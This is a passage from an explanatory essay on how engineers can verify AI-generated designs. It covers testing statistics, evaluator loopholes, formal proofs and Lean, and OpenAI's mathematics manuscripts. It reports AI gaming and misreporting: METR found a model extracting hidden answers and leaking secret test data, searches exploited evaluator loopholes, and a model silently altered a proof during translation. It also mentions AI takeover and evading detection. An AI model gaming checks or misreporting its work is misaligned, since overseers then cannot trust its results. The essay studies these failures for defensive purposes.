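Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022). He agrees that powerful AI systems could deliberately take control from humanity, but he thinks Yudkowsky's claim about checking is probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in research and development verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He gives little argument for this beyond practical experience. Supporters can point to computer chips, since people who could never design a good processor can run programs on one and see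 how fast it is.

John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, rejects Christiano's view in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find flaws that he hadn't noticed but would have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix these flaws because buyers don't know what to look for.

One of Wentworth's examples is the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows air from the room out of the window, so warm air leaks in from elsewhere to replace it. A buyer who puts a hand in front of the machine feels only the cold air and overlooks the warm air leaking in. Wentworth expects people who hand alignment research to AI to make the same kind of mistake, though he still thinks this approach has a significant chance of working.

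His evidence is only a prediction of what he would find if he surveyed household goods. One reader replied that researching popular products had mostly taught him about good features he hadn't known they had. Another pointed out that a mathematical proof may be far easier to check than an air conditioner.

Christiano and Wentworth are partly talking about different things. Christiano compares the effort of checking work with the effort of producing it, while Wentworth asks whether people know what to check. Both could be right. Engineers might check a bridge design in a tenth of the time it took to produce and still miss the property that matters most.

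Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree more directly about whether people can check an AI's work well enough before acting on it. That depends on whether the AI is trying to deceive them and what happens if they are wrong. Yudkowsky writes in the same MIRI essay that he doesn't think alignment is impossible for human science, given 100 years and unlimited retries, but he thinks there will be no second chance once an AI is powerful enough. Christiano agrees that people must succeed on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn a great deal from experiments and failures before then.

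### The dispute applied to a bridge

London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, shows how these arguments apply to a human design. When it opened in June 2000, it swayed sideways as the crowd walked across. People adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which made the bridge sway more. The owners closed it after two days. Its engineers had checked it against the standards of the time, which didn't cover this effect, although researchers in Japan had described it in 1993.

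This supports Wentworth's view of what happened before the opening. The engineers were experts who could have calculated the sway if they had known to ask about it. But Christiano's view fits what happened afterwards. The crowd revealed the fault within hours, and engineers measured it and added dampers before the bridge reopened in 2002.

The case gives little support to Yudkowsky's view, because known mechanics covered the fault and the city could close the bridge. His argument would apply better to a bridge that an AI designed with a new alloy whose ageing nobody understood. The city could refuse any material without a long record. He would reply, correctly, that this gives up part of what made the AI useful. But the AI might still find a cheaper arrangement of ordinary steel beams that engineers had overlooked and could then check, much as the 48-multiplication method took an elaborate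 search to find but takes less than a second to confirm.

However, bridge designers rarely want their bridges to fail, while people who write software sometimes want to plant a flaw. In 2024, a contributor who had spent about two years earning the trust of a small software project hid a back door in its code, which many versions of the Linux operating system use. The back door had reached some test versions of Linux before Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it while investigating why his logins were taking about half a second too long. Once he pointed it out, other experts could confirm it quickly, as Christiano would expect. But earlier checks had missed it, and Freund hadn't been looking for a back door.

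## What can testing show, and what can it miss?

Many engineering questions can't be settled by a certificate, so engineers run a design many times and count the failures. They can do this without understanding the design or knowing where it came from. A long run of passes supports a precise claim about how often the design fails, but only if certain conditions hold, and an automated search can easily break them.

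### How many passes are enough?

Suppose a design fails each test with probability p, and each test is independent of the others. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An engineer wants to claim that its failure probability is below p. Her mistake would be to accept a design that fails with probability p or more but happened to pass every test. She can keep the chance of this at or below a small number α by choosing n so that

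(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the zero-failure rule:

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001 and α = 0.05, this is 2.9957 / 0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so she needs 2,995 tests without a failure. Statisticians would say she then has 95% confidence in her claim. When p is small, the number of tests she needs for 95% confidence is about 3 divided by p.

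If the design fails one test and she repairs it, she has a new design and should start counting again, because the repair may have added a worse fault. Her 95% confidence means that a bad design would pass at most 5% of the time, not that this design has a 95% chance of being good. The share of accepted designs that are good also depends on how many of the tested designs were bad.

### Software that must almost never fail

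For the most critical software, nobody can run enough tests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a limit for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, although the aviation rules did not apply that number to software faults. The limit is reasonable because it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the zero-failure rule, an engineer would need about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure to show that a system meets the limit, which would take some 340,000 years on one unit or 340 years on a thousand.

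Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered two ways round this problem. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair but on only 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet a limit of one failure in a billion 10-hour missions after 23 repairs. But waiting for the 23rd fault to appear would take about 340,000 years. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.) Testing finds the frequent faults early, so the faults that remain are rare. Littlewood and Strigini mention data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

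The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But the versions tend to fail on the same inputs. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

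Even when teams work separately, their versions of a program can fail together more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of those and on no others. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on one input in a million, but here they fail together on one in 10,000.

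Some systems are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to even their extreme limit takes a little over a year. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Testing is also easier when the reliability target is lower. British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, for example, never assumed that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 tests, or three weeks at one a minute.

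Littlewood and Strigini also express the limit as a forecast. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000. Much greater confidence requires other grounds, which engineers traditionally get from well-understood theory, simple designs, and changing as little as possible in a proven design.

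A design from an unfamiliar search may have none of these. The tests work as well as they would on any other design, but they have to supply nearly all the evidence, which is the main drawback of opacity in testing. The track record of the AI that produced the design helps only a little. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula for development methods in which someone with no prior opinion who has seen n successes in n attempts should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successful designs out of ten, this probability is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next design will fail.

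### Tests have to resemble use

The zero-failure rule assumes that each test is a random sample of the conditions the design will meet. Suppose a program that sizes joists gives a wrong depth for one in 50 spans above 6 metres and makes no other errors. If 1% of the test orders have spans that long, the program fails one test in 5,000, and it has a 55% chance of passing all 2,995. A barn builder who needs long spans for half of his orders then gets a wrong joist once in 100 orders, which is ten times the rate the tests seemed to rule out.

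Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an operating system, which can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment is, so nobody could use a result from one site to predict reliability at the next. Random sampling also offers no protection when an opponent chooses the inputs. The Go program KataGo could win thousands of ordinary games and still lose to an opponent who exploited its weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones.

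Physical designs often need fewer tests because one severe test can replace many mild ones. A joist that carries 3 kilonewtons per metre will also carry 2. This usually doesn't work for software, which tends to fail on particular combinations of events rather than under excessive stress. It may not work for a strange physical design either. Thompson's circuit flickered in both heat and cold, so a test at the hottest temperature would not have revealed the problem in the cold.

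### Why search weakens a test

An automated search puts a huge number of designs through the same test. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is good, and the test passes every good design and 1% of the bad ones. Out of a million candidates, the test passes all 100 good designs and 9,999 of the 999,900 bad ones, so 99% of the designs it accepts are bad.

Now suppose an engineer uses the same test on designs from a colleague who gets half of them right. Only about 1% of the accepted designs are bad, because far fewer bad designs went into the test.

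Long runs of passes have the same weakness. A design that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 5% chance of passing 2,995 tests in a row. If a search tries 1,000 such designs, about 50 will pass them all, and an engineer who sees only one of those has no reason to suspect a fault.

Choosing the design with the highest score also favours designs whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose 10,000 amplifier layouts are all 60% efficient, and a surrogate model's predictions are typically off by 2 percentage points in either direction. The highest predicted efficiency will be nearly 68%, although that layout is no better than the rest.

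In these examples, the search draws each candidate at random, without regard to earlier scores. A real search builds on candidates that scored well, so once one gains points from a flaw in the evaluator, later candidates are likely to use the same flaw.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, measured how well the scores of four systems that work like AlphaEvolve carry over to unseen tests. The systems wrote programs for problems from a Japanese programming contest and saw only their scores on public tests. The researchers then scored the same programs on the contest's private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning they had fitted the public tests in ways that did not help on the private ones. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve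 lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen. The comparison covered only 30 pairs of run and problem, so each system's percentage depends on a handful of problems.

### Loopholes in the evaluator

Even an evaluator that makes no random errors can have loopholes. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit them in their mathematical problems and called this a "cheating phenomenon". Some problems required a function to be positive everywhere. A computer can't test every point, so an evaluator might check only some points, and the search could then find functions that were positive there but negative in between.

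For example, suppose the evaluator checks that f(x) is positive at every whole number. The function cos(2πx) passes because it equals 1 at all of them, but it equals −1 halfway between each pair. Checking the halfway points as well would catch this function but not cos(4πx), which equals 1 at every point checked and −1 midway between them.

An evaluator can close this gap if it also knows how steep the function can be. Suppose the checked points are a distance h apart and the slope always stays between −L and L. Every x is within h/2 of a checked point, so the function can be at most Lh/2 lower at x than at that point. If the function is above Lh/2 at every checked point, it is positive everywhere. Testing more points could not replace this mathematical reasoning about the whole function.

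Other loopholes came from evaluators that relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models. In some problems the search also drifted towards trivial solutions that scored well but were of no interest, so the mathematicians had to redesign the evaluator. These failures can arise without any intention to deceive, because the search keeps whatever scores well and a loophole is often easier to find than a solution.

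### When the score depends on what counts as cheating

Language models can find similar loopholes while they work on a task. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task.

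METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. METR's estimate of the time horizon changes enormously with the treatment of such attempts:

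| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these numbers robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and there were few long tasks to begin with. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. METR used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post before publication, but METR says that this did not change its conclusions.)

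An engineer who tests AI-written code also has to decide which passing results to count. If a program passes because it contains the expected answers, its score doesn't show that it solves the problem. She can exclude that result only if she notices how the program passed. METR warns that if future models show much less of this behaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection.

Tests can also reject good work. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of programming tasks in which a model's code has to pass tests from real software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, about 28% of the set. It found that at least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so a model could pass from memory. A search that must pass a flawed test may reject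 a correct design and keep one that happens to match the test writer's assumptions.

### Fresh tests and a ladder of evaluators

The simplest remedy is to keep some tests away from the search, as Google did with AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs to machines. Like the private contest tests, these held-out tests expose a design that has merely fitted the evaluator. But they become less useful each time an engineer sends the failures back to the search and tries again, because the held-out tests then become part of the evaluator.

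If chance is the only problem, a longer run of fresh tests solves it. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 finalists and wants at most a 5% chance that any design with a failure probability of 0.001 or more passes. She can divide the 5% by 1,000 and apply the zero-failure rule to each finalist. Each then needs 9,899 tests, about three times the 2,995 needed for a single design. More tests won't help if they all miss the same kind of failure, because a design that fails only in that way will pass however many she runs.

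Engineers can test physical designs in stages, starting with the fastest test and ending with the most realistic. Zhou and colleagues' full amplifier simulations took about 6 seconds each, so simulating a million layouts would take about 70 days. Suppose a surrogate model first cuts the million to the 10,099 in the earlier example, of which 100 are good. Simulating those takes about 17 hours. If the simulation also passes every good layout and 1% of the bad ones, 200 remain, and half of them are good. The engineers can then build ten of them and expect about five to work.

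This calculation assumes that the surrogate and the simulation make unrelated errors, but a surrogate trained on the simulation will share its errors. If the simulation leaves out how the metal heats up, a layout that overheats will pass both. Checking with the simulation catches only the errors that the surrogate added. Testing a prototype, such as either of the two finished amplifiers, doesn't depend on either model, but it shows only how one unit behaves in one laboratory.

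### Comparison with a trusted older version

When people already have a version they trust and want a new one that behaves the same way, they can give both the same inputs and investigate every difference, even if nobody knows the right answers in advance.

A recent example is Bun, a popular toolkit for running programs written in JavaScript and TypeScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust, in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner thinks this would have taken a small team of engineers a year. Root.cz's *JavaScriptový runtime Bun byl přepsán ze Zigu do Rustu za 11 dní* reports that the port cost 165,000 dollars and produced 780,000 lines. Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the port's success.

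He wanted the port because the Zig version kept producing memory faults. In a typical fault, a program releases a piece of memory but keeps using it, which can make it crash or read the wrong data. Some faults reached users even though the team was already running its tests after every change with a tool that detects them, and another tool continuously fed Bun automatically generated programs.

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. They contain about a million assertions, each checking one result. Claude kept the structure of the old code, which made the two versions easier to compare. Separate instances of Claude reviewed the changes. According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, the developers reported that the existing tests passed on every type of computer Bun supports.

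The zero-failure rule would put the failure rate below about three in a million only if the assertions were a million random samples of how people use Bun. People wrote them to check behaviour they had thought of, many of them exercise the same code, and Claude kept changing the port until they passed. They are good evidence that the port behaves like the old version in the situations they cover, but they can't reveal a difference that no test covers or a mistake that the tests' writers also made. Techzine also reports critics' claims that the developers had altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass, and that users were reporting faults the Zig version didn't have.

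Real use also provides evidence. Willison (2026) quotes Sumner's statement that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had used the port since 17 June and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison looked inside his own copy of Claude Code and found the version number of a Bun release that was not yet public, which supports the claim that Claude Code was using the port. A fault in a Bun feature that Claude Code never uses would not have shown up this way.

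The public release came on 20 August. Bun is meant to replace the older program Node.js, so Node's own tests provide a second comparison. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bun passed 403 of 415 tests for web connections but only 22 of 110 for a debugging feature, and that it is not yet fully compatible with Node. It also reports more than 2,900 issues fixed since version 1.3, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists another 166 in October. Neither total shows how many faults the port introduced, because a fixed issue may date from the Zig version or come from a newer feature.

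The port's strongest protection against memory faults comes from the Rust compiler, not from tests. The compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, rejects ordinary code that could use memory after freeing it, whatever inputs the program receives. Programmers can mark a block of code as "unsafe" to bypass some of these checks, for example when it uses a library written in another language. One early version of the port compiled without errors even though such a library would have kept using memory that Rust had already freed. An instance of Claude reviewing the code found the fault before it went into Bun.

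In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, written just before the release, Bun user Piirainen argues that the port contains so many unsafe blocks that it may not have delivered the promised safety. Sumner planned to reduce their number gradually after version 1.4. Until then, those blocks depend on testing and review, much as the Zig code did.

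## What does a formal proof guarantee?

The Rust compiler's guarantee against memory faults holds for every input. Engineers can rule out many other faults in the same way if they can state exactly what a design must do and a person or an AI can prove that the design does it. Software can then check the proof, so people don't have to follow it or know where it came from.

### How a proof assistant works

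A proof assistant is software, such as Lean, that accepts a proof only if a small trusted program can check every step. That program is the kernel. The user begins with a statement in a formal language, for example that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean also needs a definition, which is that a number is even if it equals 2 times some whole number. The proof then goes like this:

1. Let a and b be even. By definition, a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n.
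2. Therefore a + b = 2m + 2n.
3. By the distributive law, 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).
4. Since m + n is a whole number, a + b is even by definition.

The kernel checks that each step follows, by fixed rules, from the definitions, the earlier steps or theorems it has already checked. If step 3 ended in 2(m × n), the kernel would reject it. Long proofs have millions of such steps, so people and AI systems write them in shorthand, which other parts of Lean expand. As with certifying algorithms, bugs in those parts, or in an AI that wrote the proof, can't get a wrong proof accepted, because the kernel checks the expanded proof.

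A user still has to watch for a few tricks. Lean's keyword "sorry" marks a gap in a proof and lets the rest of the file run with a warning. An author can also add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, and that axiom could be the very statement to be proved. Both tricks are easy to detect because Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. A bad definition is harder to notice. If someone had defined "even" to mean any whole number, Lean would still accept the theorem about sums, but the theorem would be about whole numbers in general, not even numbers.

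### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Specifications for software can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a program takes a list of numbers, x, and should return them in increasing order as a list y. An engineer might write this specification:

For all positions i < j in y, yᵢ ≤ yⱼ.

A program that ignores x and always returns an empty list satisfies it. An empty list has no two positions to compare, so nothing in it can be out of order, and the proof takes one line. The engineer forgot to say that the output is a permutation of the input, meaning that every value occurs equally often in both. Some weaker additions look reasonable but don't close the gap:

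| Extra condition | An output it allows for the input (3, 1, 3) |
|---|---|
| None | The empty list |
| y is as long as x | (0, 0, 0) |
| y is as long as x and contains only values from x | (1, 1, 1) |
| Every value occurs equally often in x and y | (1, 3, 3), and nothing else |

An automated search rewarded for any accepted proof would probably find this loophole before it found a real sorting method. A single test on (3, 1, 3) would expose it, so a few tests are worth running even on code with a proof. Even the complete specification sets no limit on running time. A program that tries every order satisfies it, but might need 2.4 × 10¹⁸ attempts to sort 20 numbers.

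### AI-written code that comes with a proof

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) measured how often language models can write a program and its proof from a formal specification. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which checks Rust code, and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so this isn't a fair comparison, but Dafny does have an automatic solver that fills in many proof steps a Lean user has to write out.

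In those tasks, the models received the specification. Another benchmark from 2025, VERINA, also tested whether models could write one. On its 189 tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote correct code 61% of the time, a sound and complete specification 51% of the time, and a successful proof less than 4% of the time, with one attempt at each. The specification result is the most worrying for an engineer, because the kernel rejects a failed proof but nothing in the software detects an omission from the specification.

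Both benchmarks are older than the models of 2026, which can write far longer proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, reports that a model formalised all ten of its arguments in Lean. But those were mathematical theorems, so the result doesn't show how often a model can prove that a large program works.

People can concentrate on the part the kernel can't check. For example, on a public leaderboard for hard mathematical proofs, run by Lean, the organisers review each new problem before they add it, while software checks the solutions.

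### Checking an altered circuit

Chip engineers often avoid writing a full specification by using the old circuit as one. Equivalence checking determines whether a new circuit gives the same outputs as the old one for every input.

Suppose the old circuit computes (a AND b) OR (a AND c), and someone proposes a AND (b OR c), which needs one gate fewer. The checking tool feeds both circuits the same inputs and adds a comparison that outputs 1 if their results differ. A solver then determines whether any input can produce a 1. It doesn't need to try all eight inputs. If a is 0, both circuits output 0, whatever b and c are. If a is 1, both reduce to b OR c. These two cases cover all eight inputs, and in larger circuits the same kind of reasoning can cover billions at once.

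If the circuits differ, the solver returns an input that engineers can run to see the difference. If they don't, many solvers can write out a proof that a smaller program can check.

The method works well for a local change like AlphaEvolve's edit to Google's chip, because most of the circuit stays the same. Tools look for internal points that carry the same value in both circuits and compare the pieces between them. A multiplier that an AI designed from scratch might share few such points with the existing one, and multipliers are already hard for these solvers. So the less a new design resembles the existing one, the harder it may be to prove them equivalent.

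A new circuit that is equivalent to an old one also has the same mistakes as the old one. In 1994, users found that Intel's Pentium processor divided certain numbers wrongly because its lookup table was missing entries. An equivalent circuit would have made the same errors.

### Proving something about a neural network

Sometimes the finished product is itself a neural network. Its calculations are only arithmetic, so engineers can prove things about them without knowing what the numbers inside represent.

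Many networks use neurons that compute ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider a network with two of them:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output f(x) never exceeds 1 for any x from −2 to 3. A quick method bounds each neuron's output separately. The first is between 0 and 3 and the second is between 0 and 2, so f(x) is between −2 and 3, which is too loose to prove the claim. She can get a tighter bound by checking when each neuron switches on. When x is below 0, both are off and f(x) = 0. From 0 to 1, only the first is on and f(x) = x. Above 1, both are on and f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The output is therefore at most 1 for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

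A network of 300 neurons, each either on or off, has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of states, which is too many to check one by one. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues built a tool called Reluplex, which leaves each neuron's state undecided for as long as it can and rules out many combinations together. They tried it on an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, that used 45 networks, each with 300 hidden neurons, to advise an aircraft to turn left or right or to carry on. They proved that most of the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed. They also found an encounter in which one network broke a different rule. Some of their searches ran out of time before giving an answer.

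Tools have improved a great deal since then. Eight teams entered the 2025 round of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for such tools. Its benchmarks have included an image classifier with about 138 million adjustable numbers, but the task was only to verify how the classifier handles small changes to particular photos. The transformers in the benchmarks have had fewer than 100,000 adjustable numbers. Large language models can have a thousand times as many as the image classifier, and no current tool comes close to proving that one of them always behaves well.

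Besides speed, another obstacle is stating precisely what to prove. An aircraft's distance and heading are numbers, so engineers can write "straight ahead and approaching" as a few inequalities. Nobody can write a formula that picks out exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. Engineers can prove that a classifier's answer stays the same when the pixels of one photo change slightly, which is useful but much weaker than proving that it recognises pedestrians.

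### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Mathematicians have had to decide how much to trust this work, only some of which came with proofs.

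OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that "many of the proofs" have Lean versions, and promises more. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the share at about 42% of the main results, or about 156 results if each group has one main result. The rest had no Lean proof, and OpenAI has acknowledged that some of them could contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* lists problems with their proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372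 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the faults, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says that experts detected the error behind the withdrawals.

*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs. We would expect this if formalisation works, but all three depended on the same mistake, so they count as one piece of evidence. How the kernel works provides a stronger argument, because a sound kernel rejects every wrong proof, however many a model produces.

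Outside mathematicians have so far checked only some of the rest. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the work without Lean proofs. One much-discussed manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers, has no zeros in a certain region. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) quotes the mathematician Alexander Dunn, whose earlier techniques contributed to the result. Dunn believed the manuscript was correct but was still reviewing it with others in late October.

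A Lean proof may also differ from the manuscript that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to turn a written proof into Lean. The theorem was that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The theorem is true, but the written proof relied on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong. At x = 0 it gives −1, while p(0) is 1. The model quietly used the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only the words "verified in Lean" might have believed the written proof.

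Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most famous result. In September, the company announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the written paper controls the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5 derivatives, so it is a weaker result. Elsewhere, the paper and the code prove different bounds by different arguments.

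This doesn't mean the written proof is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that it is. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. People who only want to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean version, provided its final statement is the right one. But someone who wants to reuse the lemma from the paper has to check it separately. Similarly, an engineer who receives a verified program with an AI-written report explaining it should check the report separately, because the proof covers only the program.

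### Does anyone need to survey the proof?

Philosophers argued about proofs that nobody can read long before language models wrote any. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and used about 1,200 hours of computer time to check them.

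Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians must be able to survey a proof, that is, look it over and check it for themselves. Nobody could do this for the computer's part of the four-color proof, so he concluded that mathematicians knew the theorem partly by experiment, as physicists know things. He imagined mathematicians on Mars who trusted a genius called Simon so much that they came to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof, and he asked how relying on a computer was different.

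Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people survey an argument to find out whether it is a proof, so surveying is a way of checking and not part of what makes something a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that ordinary proofs already depend on experience. A mathematician who multiplies two large numbers on paper relies on her memory, eyesight and handwriting.

Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the theorem in the proof assistant Coq in 2005. People still can't survey all its steps, but they can read the statement, study the kernel and run the check again on other computers. This kind of check also answers the question about Simon, at least for AI. A mathematician who accepts a theorem because an AI is usually right relies on "Simon says", but she doesn't need to trust the AI if she accepts the theorem because a kernel has checked the proof.

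Tymoczko was probably right that some mathematical knowledge now depends on experience with machines. This makes very little difference to engineers, because they already rely on measurements, and a proof checker's kernel is likely to be more reliable than most of their instruments.

### What can still go wrong after a proof succeeds

The specification may be wrong, as it was for the sorting routine. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found an attack on the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks, although other researchers had formally proved parts of it secure. The attack didn't contradict those proofs, because it made a device reinstall a key it had already used, and the proofs didn't cover when a device should install a key.

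The mathematical model of the physical world may also be wrong. Suppose a program has been proved to always pick a joist whose calculated sag is within the limit. If the sawmill delivers softer wood than the calculation assumes, the proof still holds, but the floor could sag too much. Many proofs about neural networks similarly assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run the networks. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited this rounding to construct images that a network misclassified even though a verification tool had certified it as safe on them.

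Finally, people have to trust the checker and everything else the proof assumes. Researchers have found roughly one critical bug a year in Coq's kernel, though someone would usually have to exploit such a bug deliberately to prove something false. Problems more often come from what surrounds a verified program. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems in 2017 and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the code that connected the verified parts to the network and the disk, three in the specifications, and two in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols the proofs covered.

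A proof leaves people much less to test and review, but it doesn't remove the need for either. They can read a one-page specification carefully, measure the wood, and test the connecting code.

### Can a system be accurate, trusted and human-level?

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of these properties. This sounds like bad news for anyone who hopes to rely on AI engineers, but the result depends on unusually strict definitions:

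- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may decline to answer.
- It is trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate, whatever their reasons.
- It is human-level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The proof adapts ideas from Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Let A be a system that judges whether programs always stop, and assume for simplicity that A itself always finishes and involves no chance. Now write a program G that does the following:

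1. It asks A whether G always stops.
2. If A answers yes, G runs forever.
3. If A gives any other reply, G stops.

If A answers yes, G runs forever and A is wrong. An accurate A therefore never answers yes, so G always reaches the third step and stops. A would also be wrong to answer no, so it has to decline. But a person who assumes that A is accurate can follow this argument and conclude that G stops. She has solved a problem that A can't solve, so A isn't human-level.

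Panigrahy and Sharan extend the argument to systems that use chance or may never finish, and to other questions about programs, such as whether a program ever does something harmful. The problem remains even if A gives probabilities that only have to be within 25 percentage points of the truth. There is still a program that provably stops at least 99% of the time, but on which A always declines to answer.

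The mathematics seems sound, but its practical importance is small. The person proves that G stops by assuming that A is accurate. If she believes this only because A has passed many tests, her conclusion about G is no more certain than those tests can make it, even though the definitions count it as provably correct. The definition of human-level is also far stricter than ordinary usage, because a system that outperformed every engineer on every real project would still not qualify if it declined to answer about G.

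The result also doesn't show that people reason better than machines, and Panigrahy and Sharan say this isn't their goal. A similar program could ask a particular engineer, Alice, whether it will stop, and run forever if she says yes. If Alice never makes a false claim, she can't say yes, but a colleague who trusts her can work out that the program stops.

Engineers can accept a system that is accurate and trusted but not human-level in this sense. An example is an AI that answers only when Lean's kernel has accepted its proof, assuming that the kernel is sound and the specifications are right. It would decline to answer about G and perhaps about many ordinary programs, which engineers would have to test or redesign. The theorem applies equally to an AI that reasons exactly as a person does, because it concerns which problems a system can solve, not how it solves them.

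## Who can review work that nobody can trace?

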